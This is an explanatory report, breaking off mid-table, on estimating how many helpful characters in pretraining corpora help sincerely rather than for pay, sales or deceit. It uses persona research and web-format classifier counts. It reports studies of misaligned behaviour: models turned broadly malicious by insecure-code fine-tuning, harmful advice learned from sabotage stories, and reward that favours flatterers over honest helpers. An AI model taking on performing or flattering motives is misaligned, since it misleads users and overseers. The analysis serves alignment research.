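# Measuring how many helpful characters in pretraining text are sincere and how many are performing

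## What the sincere and performed mix is, and why researchers want to measure it

The sincere and performed mix of a body of training text is the balance between its sincere and performing helpful characters. Sincere characters help at least partly because they care about the other person's good, while performing characters help only for other reasons, such as pay, sales, reputation or deceit. Language models learn from both kinds, and AI assistants seem to take much of their character from the people and fictional figures in their training text. Anyone who wants an assistant to care about its users, and not just appear to, therefore has a reason to measure the mix in the text it learned from before it was trained to be helpful.

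### How models come to imitate helpers

Developers make an assistant in two stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text crawled mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which has no settled role. It can write the bottom half of a news report when given the top half, or answer a question from a plumbing forum the way people on that forum would. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by giving it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjusting its parameters to make the replies they prefer more probable.

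Predicting what people write requires some understanding of them. In this report, a character is any speaker, author or depicted agent whose traits a model can infer from text and imitate. Research papers usually say "persona", which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines as the traits, values and style that persist across documents from one speaker. By this definition, someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still be one persona, as long as their values stay the same.

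### The persona selection model

The idea that assistants are characters of this sort had circulated for several years before Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) named it and stated it carefully in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on the blog of Anthropic's alignment team. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people, and real and fictional AI systems. Post-training then draws out one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. Users deal mainly with that character, and its traits largely explain how the system behaves. In one of their examples, a base model completes a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write David, the model has to represent a man who appears to help while wanting something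 else.

Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from odd results in fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Researchers trained models to slip security holes into code, and the models then expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Others trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it began to answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century, even saying that the United States had 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of character would write such a thing. Someone who plants holes in a stranger's code is probably malicious, so training on that code strengthens the malicious characters the model can play. A variation on the experiment supports this explanation. When researchers rewrote the prompts so that the user openly asked for insecure code, the broad malice did not appear, because code that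 was much the same no longer implied a malicious writer.

Assistants also behave in ways that suggest a human source. Claude models speak of "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and one that ran a vending business told a customer it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded this behavior.

Studies of the networks' internals also support this. One pattern of activity that controls broad malice in fine-tuned models also appears when a model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary pretraining text. Another group of researchers found an "Assistant axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how Assistant-like its present character is. The axis already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) adds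 independent support, reporting that simple classifiers could detect emotional content in the internal activity of base models as accurately as in that of their instruction-tuned versions. If the characters most similar to the Assistant are professionals, then many of them are paid to help, and whether they are sincere or performing is an open question.

A sceptic can object that much of this explains results after they were known. If the insecure-code models had stayed friendly, a defender could have counted that as support too, by pointing out that most insecure code comes from careless programmers. The defender can reply that the training examples were more blatant than ordinary carelessness, and that the bird names are hard to interpret any other way. Still, predictions registered in advance would be stronger evidence.

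Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the Assistant is a mask on an alien agent with its own purposes; at the other, the network is a neutral engine that simulates the Assistant and has no goals. One of their observations counts against the strictest engine view, on which a post-trained model still only predicts text. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a text in the user's voice, in which a coin flip would decide between a probability puzzle and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued with the side of the coin that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time, while its base model gave the two sides near-even odds across many variants. The Assistant's preferences appeared to shape text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues note that the mask view can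 explain this if the network itself has taken on preferences like the Assistant's, and a looser engine view can explain it if the Assistant's traits leak into whatever the model writes.

In a later paper, *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on short stories about human helpers with arbitrary quirks, such as talking about bees when told not to do something. The Assistant then showed the same quirks in ordinary chats. No coherent character from pretraining is likely to have had that habit, so the paper describes the transfer as pattern matching on the model's internal states and says that it complicates the persona selection model. It argues that a single trait can pass from a human character to the Assistant without the model choosing a whole persona. The mix of sincere and performing characters would matter under either explanation, but through a different mechanism.

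### Why good behaviour leaves the motive open

Suppose two assistants answer every post-training question equally well. One imitates a character who wants the user to be better off, and the other imitates a character who wants the approval that good answers bring. The reward depends only on the answers, so it is the same for both assistants.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes the general version of this problem. It treats an AI's conduct as the product of "cognitive patterns", computations inside the network that gain influence when the behaviour they cause earns reward. Quite different motives can earn equally high reward. A model might seek reward for its own sake, do well in training as a means to some distant goal, or have a patchwork of narrow habits that together score highly. Because reward doesn't distinguish between these motives, which one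 the model ends up with depends on what the post calls implicit priors, such as how simple a motive is to represent and what the model learned to imitate in pretraining. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that this matters because motives that produce the same conduct in training can lead to radically different conduct once the system is in use.

Applying this to helpers is an inference, but a short one, and Bayes' rule makes it exact. Treat post-training as evidence about which character the Assistant is:

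P(sincere | replies) / P(performing | replies) = [P(sincere) / P(performing)] × [P(replies | sincere) / P(replies | performing)]

The left side is the odds, after post-training, that the model's Assistant is a sincere helper. The first bracket on the right is the same odds before post-training, as set by pretraining. The second compares how likely each character was to give the replies that developers rewarded. If both would have given exactly those replies, the second bracket equals 1 and post-training doesn't change the odds. For example, odds of three to one in favour of a sincere helper would stay at three to one.

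Marks and colleagues discuss this picture of fine-tuning and judge it somewhat too strong for the evidence, so the equation is an idealisation. Two experimental results still give it some support. In the insecure-code variation, the implied motive changed what a model learned from the same code. *Story Imprinting* trained a model on stories in which a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets while the narration hints, through posture and gesture alone, that the helper dislikes the work. The model then chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 16% of the time, compared with 43% after training on neutral stories. The advice was sound in both sets of stories, but the helper's attitude carried over to the model.

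### Whether later training washes the mix out

The argument is weakest in requiring the second bracket of the equation to be exactly 1, because small departures compound. If each of 1,000 independent training episodes favoured the sincere character by 1%, the bracket would reach about 21,000, and a starting balance of three to one in either direction would hardly matter. Training could also favour the performing character. A sincere friend sometimes says what the user does not want to hear, so a flatterer will outscore the friend where raters reward pleasantness.

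The main objection to measuring the mix is that heavy post-training may reshape or replace the characters a model inherited. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts that imitation will matter less as developers optimise behaviour harder, and Marks and colleagues allow that much larger post-training could produce agency that belongs to no character. Experiments on small models show that values taught late in training can fade. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) taught an 8-billion-parameter model compassion for animals with about 3,000 synthetic documents. Its lead over a model that had learned from question-and-answer pairs was gone after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction training. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that the subject of the later training also matters. Their compassion-trained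 model scored 60.2% on a test of moral reasoning about animals. After fine-tuning on code it scored 65.2%, which was not a significant change. Fine-tuning on general helpfulness data instead lowered the score to 35.7%, which is evidence against the assumption that training in helpfulness strengthens care.

However, both experiments added a value late and in a small amount, whereas helpful characters appear throughout a pretraining corpus. Dispositions that form early also seem to last better. Minder and colleagues added short first-person reflections on values to training text, either throughout pretraining or only near its end, and gave every model the same post-training. The models trained on the reflections throughout followed the intended values more closely, and their lead on risky choices in unfamiliar dilemmas grew from about 4 points to 19 as the experiment scaled up. *Tracing Persona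 Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the model after post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), extra documents about well-behaved AI cut a misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and post-training weakened but did not remove this effect.

The reply is valid but limited. Inherited dispositions survive ordinary post-training in weakened form. But Minder and colleagues also found that the benefit shrank when the post-training data did not match the character from pretraining, and they post-trained models only to imitate example answers, without reinforcement learning. It is unclear how much of the mix would outlast the long reinforcement learning that current assistants go through.

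### Who counts as a sincere helper

Take a laptop that will not charge, and four invented people who all give the same sound first advice: try another cable.

- A forum volunteer writes it to a stranger at midnight and comes back the next day to ask whether it worked.
- A support agent reads it from a script, politely and correctly, with an eye on the end of the shift.
- An affiliate reviewer puts it in an article about the best charging cables and earns a commission on each one that readers buy through the link.
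- A confidence trickster says it over the telephone to win trust, then asks for remote access to the laptop.

All four are helpful-seeming characters because their words look helpful, whatever their motives. The volunteer, who wants the stranger's laptop to work, is a sincere helper, meaning someone who helps at least partly because they care about the other person's good. The agent, the reviewer and the trickster are performing helpers, who help only for other reasons.

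These labels describe a person's motive for helping, not the quality of the help. The agent's advice is as good as the volunteer's. The labels also don't depend on the setting. A volunteer who answered only to climb the forum's rankings would be a performing helper, and a reviewer who tested cables because bad ones start house fires would be a sincere one, even if the reviewer earned a commission.

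Many real helpers have several reasons at once. A nurse who draws a salary and also wants her patients to recover is a sincere helper, because the definition requires only that the patient's good be among her reasons. Being paid therefore doesn't show whether she is sincere. Better evidence comes from cases where pay doesn't explain what she does, as when she stays past the end of her shift because a patient's breathing worries her. The words "at least partly" set a low threshold. A rule that required care to be the main reason would exclude some nurses and lower the count of sincere helpers, so a figure for the mix is hard to interpret unless the rule is reported with it.

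Motive is also distinct from honesty. Lies are evidence about motive, but a helper can perform without ever telling one. The philosopher John Searle studied speech acts, the things people do in speaking, such as promising or apologising, and gave each a sincerity condition. For a promise, the speaker must intend to do the thing. Searle thought an insincere promise was still a promise, though some philosophers disagree. Wording alone cannot settle such questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry gives the example of a sleeper who mutters "I hereby promise" without promising anything. By Searle's condition, the support agent who says that a new cable will go out today, and means it, is sincere even while caring nothing for the customer. The trickster who promises a refund without intending to give it is insincere, and so is the nurse who tells a frightened child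 that the needle won't hurt, although the nurse says it for the child's sake.

Paid warmth falls between these cases. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild distinguished surface acting, in which people manage the feelings they show, from deep acting, in which they work on the feelings themselves. An agent who says "I'm so sorry about that" and feels nothing is surface acting. One who pictures the customer's ruined afternoon until they feel some real regret is deep acting, which is the hardest case for the definition. This agent is a sincere helper if the regret becomes one of their reasons for helping, but is still performing if it only makes the apology more convincing. Simply Psychology's *Emotional Labor theory* points out that an organisation can observe only what its workers show, and a reward signal in post-training has the same limit.

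### The sincere share and its units

With the two kinds defined, the mix reduces to one number:

sincere share = sincere helpers ÷ (sincere helpers + performing helpers)

Both counts include only characters whose motive a reader can classify, and both need a stated weighting. Excluding the unclassified characters can hide a lot of uncertainty. Suppose that of 1,000 helpful-seeming characters, 300 are sincere, 200 are performing and 500 give no clue. The sincere share is 60% of the classified characters, but the true figure among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Any report of the share should therefore include the number of unclassified characters.

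The choice of unit and weight can change the result just as much. An imaginary corpus of three documents illustrates this. The first is a forum thread of 3,000 tokens in which four volunteers each post one helpful reply. The second is a support transcript of 2,000 tokens in which one agent following a script makes twelve helpful remarks. The third is an affiliate review of 1,000 tokens by one reviewer, which counts as one long utterance. In the last two rows of the table, the review occurs five times in training because several websites carry copies of it.

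| Unit and weight | Sincere | Performing | Sincere share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Tokens | 3,000 | 3,000 | 50% |
| Documents | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Helpful utterances | 4 | 13 | 24% |
| Tokens, with repetitions | 3,000 | 7,000 | 30% |
| Documents, with repetitions | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The text is the same in every row, but the share ranges from 14% to 67%. Real corpora show similar gaps. Minder and colleagues added reflections to about 10% of training documents, but this increased the number of tokens by only about 0.55%, so the intervention looks about eighteen times larger when measured by documents than by tokens. They also trained one of their models on every reflection twice.

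Counting tokens, including repeated text, comes closest to measuring what a model is exposed to, because pretraining adjusts the model token by token. Counting characters instead measures how varied the characters are. This is difficult because a volunteer who posts in a thousand threads is one persona under Minder and colleagues' definition, but crawled text often gives no way to link the posts.

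No way of weighting the characters is sure to predict their effect on the finished assistant. In *Story Imprinting*, 100 stories of sabotage out of 6,000 (1.7%) made the Assistant give harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude. Characters who resembled the Assistant also had more influence. When helpful and dismissive characters had rival quirks and equal numbers of stories, the Assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%. A small group of performing helpers who sound much like an assistant could therefore have more effect than their share suggests.

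No published study appears to have measured what share of the helpful characters in a pretraining corpus are sincere. The closest work measures personality or style. *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* (2022) compares the traits of language models with those of datasets used to train them, including English Wikipedia and a collection of 11,038 novels by unpublished authors. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) uses stylistic features of pretraining text as stand-ins for personality, such as the frequency of commands for assertiveness and of impersonal phrasing for low agreeableness. Neither approach measures motive, so a confidence trickster who writes agreeable prose could score the same as a sincere helper.

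Researchers have also applied Hochschild's categories to models, rather than to the text they learn from. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) sorts a model's choices in emotional situations into surface acting, deep acting and genuine expression. With no persona, GPT-5.4 chose deep acting 68% of the time and genuine expression 22%. When it played named characters from existing works, the figures were 36.6% and 34.0%. The paper attributes the strong default preference for deep acting to the model's training distribution, but a finished model's choices also reflect its post-training. Samples from base models avoid that problem, but they still show what a model learned, not how many sincere helpers the text contained.

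## Counting the kinds of web page in which people help

Several groups have counted the kinds of web page in a pretraining corpus, but not the helpers on those pages. Linguists call the kind of text on a page its register, and machine-learning researchers usually call it a format or genre. Format is separate from topic. For example, a forum thread about feeding dogs and a pet shop's dog food page share a topic but differ in format.

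A page's format gives some evidence about the writer's motive because it narrows down who is writing and what they stand to gain. Of the four people who gave advice about the laptop, the volunteer would appear in a forum thread, while the support agent's advice would probably also be on the company's help pages. A corpus with far more text from volunteers than from sellers probably has a higher sincere share than a corpus dominated by sellers. This inference is loose, but it rests on counts covering hundreds of billions of tokens, far more than anyone could read to judge each helper individually.

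### How WebOrganizer sorts pages

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes WebOrganizer, a pair of classifiers that sort web pages by topic and by format. Earlier corpora combined named sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and collections of books, so their contents were roughly known. Recent corpora often come entirely from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages. WebOrganizer provides a summary of what is in these corpora, which their makers do not offer.

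Wettig and colleagues began by looking through existing website directories and drafting a list of formats. They used a large language model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, to classify sample pages by format, then revised the definitions after reading its answers. For example, they merged comment sections and discussion forums because the model often had trouble telling them apart. The final list had 24 formats.

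Some of the definitions relate to motive. A guide to fixing a laptop counts as a tutorial if it appears on an instruction site such as WikiHow, but as customer support if it appears on a company's site and covers that company's products. According to its definition, an organisation's "about" page may contain self-promotion.

Next, the large model labelled 100,000 pages. The prompt for each page contained its web address, up to 50,000 characters of its text, the 24 definitions lettered A to X, and five worked examples of difficult cases. The researchers shuffled the definitions and examples for each page because language models tend to favour options in certain positions. They recorded the probability the model gave to each of the 24 letters, rather than only the letter it chose. For example, a page might be labelled 70% tutorial and 25% customer support, with the rest spread over other formats.

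Running a 405-billion-parameter model over a whole corpus takes too much compute, so Wettig and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model to reproduce its probabilities, a technique known as distillation. They trained the small model first on about a million labels from an 8-billion-parameter model, and then on 80,000 of the 405-billion-parameter model's labels. They used the remaining 20,000 pages for tuning and testing.

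Finally, they ran the small classifier over a corpus of 200 billion tokens and gave each page its most probable format. This corpus was what remained of 1.6 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text after simple rules had removed garbled or repetitive pages and duplicates had then been removed. The shares reported below are therefore "unfiltered" only in that no quality filter had yet been applied.

Wettig and colleagues had a computer group similar pages automatically, without written definitions, and found that the groups followed topic much more than format. On a scale where 0 means that two ways of sorting are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical, the automatic groups scored 0.46 against WebOrganizer's topics and 0.13 against its formats. Splitting the corpus into 576 groups instead of 24 barely changed this. Automatic grouping would therefore tend to separate plumbing pages from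 cooking pages, and would not help much in telling a neighbour's advice from a shop's.

### How far to trust the labels

On test pages, the small classifier chose the same format as the large model 91.8% of the time on average, and 80.5% of the time for the format it handled worst. Both figures cover only the 79% of pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident, so the two models are known to agree on about 73% of all pages (0.79 × 0.918). Their agreement on the other 21%, where the large model was less confident, is unreported. Those pages probably include many of the ones that matter most for judging motive, such as a company blog that teaches a skill and then recommends the company's own product.

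The figures also measure agreement with another model, whose own labels vary slightly. When Wettig and colleagues reshuffled the definitions and examples, the large model gave the same format for 97% of the confident pages. They estimate that distillation adds a further error of about 5%. An outside check would need separately annotated pages. *Babbar26 main x genre* (2026) provides 1,133 in five languages, but it divides them into only five genres, a much coarser scheme than WebOrganizer's.

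Classification errors distort the counts of rare formats most. The classifier labels 0.8% of the corpus as Q&A forums. If it mislabeled just 0.4% of all other text as Q&A, half of the apparent Q&A text would be something else. An error of that size would have little effect on the count for a format as common as product pages.

### Peer help and organisational voices

The table lists nine formats in which help often occurs and each one's share of all tokens in the corpus. The last column sorts the formats into two groups. This grouping is an illustration made for this report and is not part of WebOrganizer.

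| Format | Share of tokens | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | Organisational |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | Peer |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | Peer |
| Organisations' news | 3.4% | Organisational |
| Spam and ads | 2.2% | Organisational |
| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7% | Organisational |
| Q&A forums | 0.8% | Peer |
| Customer support | 0.8% | Organisational |
| FAQs | 0.4% | Organisational |

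The peer group, text in which people mostly help each other without charging, makes up 12.7% of the corpus. The organisational group, text in which a company, institution or advertiser addresses the public, makes up 20.0%. The corpus therefore has about 0.64 tokens of peer text for every token of organisational text. If every peer were sincere and every organisation were performing, sincere helpers would account for 39% of the two groups' combined text.

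Most of the peer group's text comes from comment sections. These include Reddit threads where strangers diagnose each other's cars, but also arguments under news stories, which may contain no help. Leaving comment sections out lowers the ratio to about 0.22. Other equally defensible choices change the result even more.

| Choice | Peer | Organisational | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine formats, grouped as above | 12.7% | 20.0% | 0.64 |
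| Comment sections left out | 4.4% | 20.0% | 0.22 |
| Tutorials counted as organisational | 9.1% | 23.6% | 0.39 |
| Only product pages and spam counted as organisational | 12.7% | 13.7% | 0.93 |
| Product pages left out | 12.7% | 8.5% | 1.49 |
| Personal blogs counted as peer help | 35.6% | 20.0% | 1.78 |

Each row is defensible. Many tutorials come from businesses funded by advertising, so counting them all as peer help is generous. Product pages often just list sizes and prices, and it is unclear whether such pages contain a helpful-seeming character at all. Personal blogs are the largest format in the corpus, at 22.9%, and include both the parent who explains how they got a baby to sleep and the one who is paid to praise a brand of cot. The ratio ranges from 0.22 to 1.78, a factor of eight, because the rows differ on which formats contain help and whose help it is, not because of classifier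 errors.

The count can miss performing helpers such as the affiliate reviewer from the laptop example. An article by that reviewer on the ten best charging cables would be a listicle, a format that makes up 3.1% of the corpus and belongs to neither group. If the reviewer wrote it as a personal story, it would count as a blog. The organisational group therefore includes people who openly sell but misses many sellers who write as independent advisers.

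Counting characters instead of tokens would probably raise the share of peers, because a forum thread can contain a dozen people where a product page of the same length has one anonymous voice. Page labels alone aren't enough to calculate the size of the increase.

The ratio will differ in other corpora. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) uses the same 24 formats to compare web text across languages, and *FLUX* (2026) also uses WebOrganizer's framework to describe a newer corpus, in which low-value formats remain rare after cleaning. The proxy's main advantage is that anyone with such labels can repeat the calculation in minutes.

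### A second count by register

A second count uses different crawls, a different classifier and different categories. It comes from HPLT v2, a corpus in 193 languages that Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) present in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*. They extracted it from 4.5 petabytes of web pages, mostly from the Internet Archive and the rest from Common Crawl.

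Its labels follow a scheme from linguistics that began with CORE, the Corpus of Online Registers of English. *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) describes CORE as nearly 50,000 web texts drawn from the open web and annotated under eight main registers. Three of these matter for counting help:

- How-to covers recipes and instructions.
- Interactive discussion covers forums.
- Informational persuasion covers advertisements and commercial sites.

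*Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) includes sample how-to, discussion and persuasion texts. The how-to text explains how to give a talk in front of a class. In the discussion text, someone asks what to do when they can't get a mix right, and another person advises them to stop and move on. The persuasion text describes a cabin of rough-sawn pine behind a split-rail fence. It might help a buyer, but it doesn't show anyone helping another person.

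The HPLT classifier was trained on hand-labelled pages in five languages, with a ninth register added for machine-translated text. It scores each register separately and applies every label that scores at least 0.4, so a page can have several labels or none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds, averages 77% across those five languages.

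In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model on each register of English text. They report about 100 billion tokens of how-to text, 314 billion of discussion and 421 billion of informational persuasion. If how-to and discussion count as peer help and informational persuasion counts as sales, the ratio of peer help to sales is 414 to 421, or about 0.98. This is about 50% higher than WebOrganizer's 0.64.

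Much of the gap could come from how the two schemes define their categories. Informational persuasion is narrower than the six organisational formats, since a press release or an FAQ page may well count as narrative or informational description instead. WebOrganizer's closest equivalent to informational persuasion is product pages plus spam. With only those on the organisational side, its ratio is 0.93, which is close to the other scheme's ratio.

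That near agreement is partly luck, because HPLT's other differences also affect the ratio. Burchell and colleagues set their text extraction software to discard comments. This can leave forum threads in place, but it removes many conversations under articles and blog posts, so HPLT should have less discussion than WebOrganizer's corpus. That would lower HPLT's ratio, so it can't explain why the ratio is higher.

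Pages with more than one label complicate the comparison further. A page that teaches readers to lay a floor and sells them the boards can be both how-to and persuasion. Burchell and colleagues report that 23.6% of the English data has more than one label. Among pages with a single label, they give 1.8% for how-to, 6.5% for discussion and 10.8% for persuasion, which lowers the ratio of how-to and discussion to persuasion to 0.77. Myntti and colleagues list 781 billion tokens for "description", a subdivision of informational description, but only 695 billion for informational description as a whole, possibly because the smaller figure leaves out pages with several main registers and the larger one includes them.

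The last difference between the two corpora is how they were cleaned. HPLT v2 comes in a deduplicated version and a cleaned version, which also drops documents under 500 characters, pages made up of very short lines, and pages that score badly on a set of quality rules. Myntti and colleagues used the deduplicated version because cleaning might remove some registers more than others. WebOrganizer's corpus had already been filtered with similar rules. This filtering probably removed more sales text than conversation, since short fragments and repeated phrases are common on shop pages, but neither paper reports the effect on each format.

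The two counts agree best on explicit instruction. HPLT has 0.24 times as much how-to text as persuasion, and WebOrganizer has 0.26 times as much tutorial text as product pages and spam. Counting only HPLT's single-label pages lowers its ratio to 0.17. By these counts, there is about four to six times as much text that sells as text that teaches. Including discussion brings the overall ratio close to even, but neither scheme records how much of that discussion is help.

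### What Essential-Web adds

WebOrganizer gives each page only one format, so a tutorial that ends in a sales pitch has to be labeled either a tutorial or a product page. Wettig and colleagues suggest allowing multiple labels as an improvement. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) does this for a much larger corpus of 23.6 billion English pages, or 24 trillion tokens. Each page is labeled in 12 categories covering its subject, type, difficulty and quality, with an optional second label in each category for pages that fit two descriptions.

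Two of the 12 categories describe the type of page. One repeats WebOrganizer's 24 formats, and the other is a separate list that includes "Promotional / Advertisement", "E-Commerce / Marketplace", "Social / Forum" and "Reviews / Criticism". Researchers can search for combinations of the two. Pages labelled as tutorials in the first list and as promotional in the second are good candidates for help meant to sell something, and so are personal blogs with a promotional label. WebOrganizer's own labels would count the promotional tutorials as peer help and leave out the promotional blogs. Such a search would show how much of the apparent peer help has a visible commercial purpose. It would still miss any purpose the writer hides, as would labels aimed at commercial bias.

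The labels came from distillation again. A model with 32 billion parameters labelled 104.6 million pages, and a half-billion-parameter model learned from these to label the rest, which took about 90,000 hours of processor time. Hojel and colleagues compared its answers with those of two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a version of Cohen's kappa. This statistic measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

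κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The small model scored 0.88 for WebOrganizer's formats and 0.83 for the separate list of page types, on about 2,000 random pages. Both scores are somewhat inflated because two answers counted as agreeing if they shared any label.

People agreed with each other much less. Six annotators, in two groups of three, labelled 1,150 documents using four of the 12 categories. Kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 between pairs of people, and from 0.48 to 0.74 between a person and a strong model. Hojel and colleagues use this to justify taking models as the standard. More worryingly, it could also mean that the models share a consistent convention for cases that people find unclear. These scores average over format, subject, depth of reasoning and educational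 level, so people may agree better on format alone. If they do not, disagreement over what counts as a tutorial would affect any ratio built on the labels, even if a classifier reproduces them faithfully.

Essential-Web also shows how much repetition a crawl contains. It started with 248.4 billion pages from 101 snapshots of Common Crawl, and 72% of them were exact or near copies of others. Many copies are the same page captured again months later, but shop descriptions and press releases also spread from site to site. Removing duplicates before training therefore changes the share of each kind of page in the data.

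HPLT's crawls mostly end by 2022, and so do the Common Crawl snapshots behind WebOrganizer's corpus. Both counts therefore describe a web that people wrote almost entirely themselves. Essential-Web continues into 2024, by which time chatbots were writing tutorials, product descriptions and forum answers. A helpful character that a model wrote is hard to classify as either sincere or performing. Essential-Web has a label for machine-generated pages, but it probably doesn't pick out fluent chatbot writing, because the examples given for it are placeholder text and gibberish.

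### What a page label cannot show

The peer-to-organisational ratio makes several assumptions, and writing out the sincere share by format makes them visible. For each format, let *w* be its share of all tokens, *h* the fraction of its text that belongs to helpful-seeming characters with a classifiable motive, and *s* the fraction of that helpful text that comes from sincere ones. Then, weighting by tokens:

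sincere share = sum of (*w* × *h* × *s*) ÷ sum of (*w* × *h*)

WebOrganizer supplies only *w*. The proxy sets *h* to the same value for all nine formats and to zero for the other fifteen, and sets *s* to 1 for peers and 0 for organisations. The 39% figure comes from these values.

More realistic values can change the result substantially. Suppose that 80% of the help from peers and 30% of the help from organisations is sincere, and that organisational pages contain half as much help per token as peer pages. The sincere share rises to 58%. If we also suppose that only a tenth of the text in comment sections is help, the share falls back to 47%. These values are invented, but they are consistent with the format counts.

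There are good reasons to doubt that *s* is 0 for organisations. A product page for a child's car seat may warn parents that the seat doesn't fit some cars, although the warning will reduce sales. The warning could come from fear of a lawsuit or from a designer's concern about children in crashes. WebOrganizer's product page category includes university course descriptions, and its organisational formats cover charities, hospitals and government agencies as well as companies. A hospice that explains how to apply for a carer's allowance would count as an organisational voice.

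The value for peers is just as uncertain. Many forums display points or ranks for popular answers, so some of their good answers come from people who only want to climb the rankings. A seller can also join a thread under an ordinary name and recommend their own product. The classifier labels each page as a whole, so a thread gets the same label whether its answers come from generous experts, people seeking rank, sellers or a mix of all three.

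The ratio can still be useful for comparing corpora. If product pages are, say, 20% sincere in one corpus, they are probably about that sincere in another built the same way, so a large difference in format shares would be some evidence that the mix of sincere and performing characters differs too. This argument is weaker when the two corpora used different methods to select pages within each format. For example, keeping only the most thoughtful forum threads could change *s* without changing *w*.

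Page labels are least useful for counting helpers who are described in a text rather than writing it. Creative writing makes up 1.9% of WebOrganizer's corpus, or nearly 4 billion tokens, but the label doesn't distinguish a poem about the sea from a novel about a devoted nurse. A model may still learn more about motive from fiction than from most forums, because a narrator can state outright that a neighbour is being kind to get the house. News articles, memoirs and interviews, which fall under other formats, also describe many people helping and being helped. Counting these characters would require examining each helper on a page separately.

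## How quality filters change the balance

The format counts above describe web text that developers have cleaned but not yet filtered for quality. Before training, many developers also score documents with a classifier, called a quality filter, and keep only the highest-scoring ones. Wettig and colleagues applied two widely used filters, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext, to their 200-billion-token corpus, kept about 30 billion tokens each time, and counted the formats again. By their figures, the ratio of peer to organisational text rises from about 0.64 before filtering to 1.27 after FineWeb-Edu and 3.2 after DCLM-fasttext. Neither filter scores documents on motive, so the change is a side effect of selecting for something else.

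### What the filters score

FineWeb-Edu comes from *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had a large language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rate the educational quality of 460,000 random web pages from 0 to 5. They then trained a small classifier to predict these ratings and used it to score their whole crawl. Keeping only pages that score at least 3 removes about 92% of the data and leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a language model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu. Models trained on the selected pages do much better on tests such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

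The rating depends on what a reader could learn from the page. A clear explanation of why batteries lose charge should score well whether a teacher wrote it for pupils or a battery company wrote it to attract customers.

DCLM-fasttext comes from DataComp-LM, a project that compares ways of selecting training data. It uses fastText, a very simple kind of classifier that learns how much each word or pair of neighbouring words should raise or lower a page's score. Its makers trained it to tell a reference set of good text from random web pages. The group that publishes it, mlfoundations, lists two sources for the reference set:

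- OpenHermes 2.5 is a synthetic dataset of instructions and replies for training general-purpose assistants.
- ELI5, short for "explain like I'm five", is a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The project used questions together with the answers that had the most votes.

Wettig and colleagues describe the combined set as mostly GPT-4 conversations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that instructions and question-and-answer text dominate it, whereas older filters used Wikipedia or books as their standard of quality.

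The ELI5 answers in the reference set come from people who explain things to strangers for free, though some may do it for the votes. The OpenHermes replies come from a model trained to be helpful. The random web pages used as examples of low quality must include many by generous people. A page scores well if it sounds like an assistant or a popular explainer, whatever its author's motive.

Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, calculated how strongly individual words raise or lower the DCLM-fasttext score. The 15 words that raise it most include "Why", "Answer:", "Additionally,", "assistant.", "Question:", "ELI5" and "AI". The 15 that lower it most include "Comment", "Posted", "Post", "About" and "Re:".

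For the laptop that won't charge, the affiliate reviewer could write an article that opens with "Why won't my laptop charge?", gives a neat answer, and continues with "Additionally, check the cable." The volunteer's useful advice might be half a sentence in an old thread full of "Posted" and "Re:". On these words alone, the reviewer's page would score higher. The score depends on all the words on a page, so this doesn't mean that reviewers usually outscore volunteers, but nothing in the method prevents it.

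### Which kinds of page survive

The table gives each format's share of tokens before and after filtering.

| Format | Unfiltered | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
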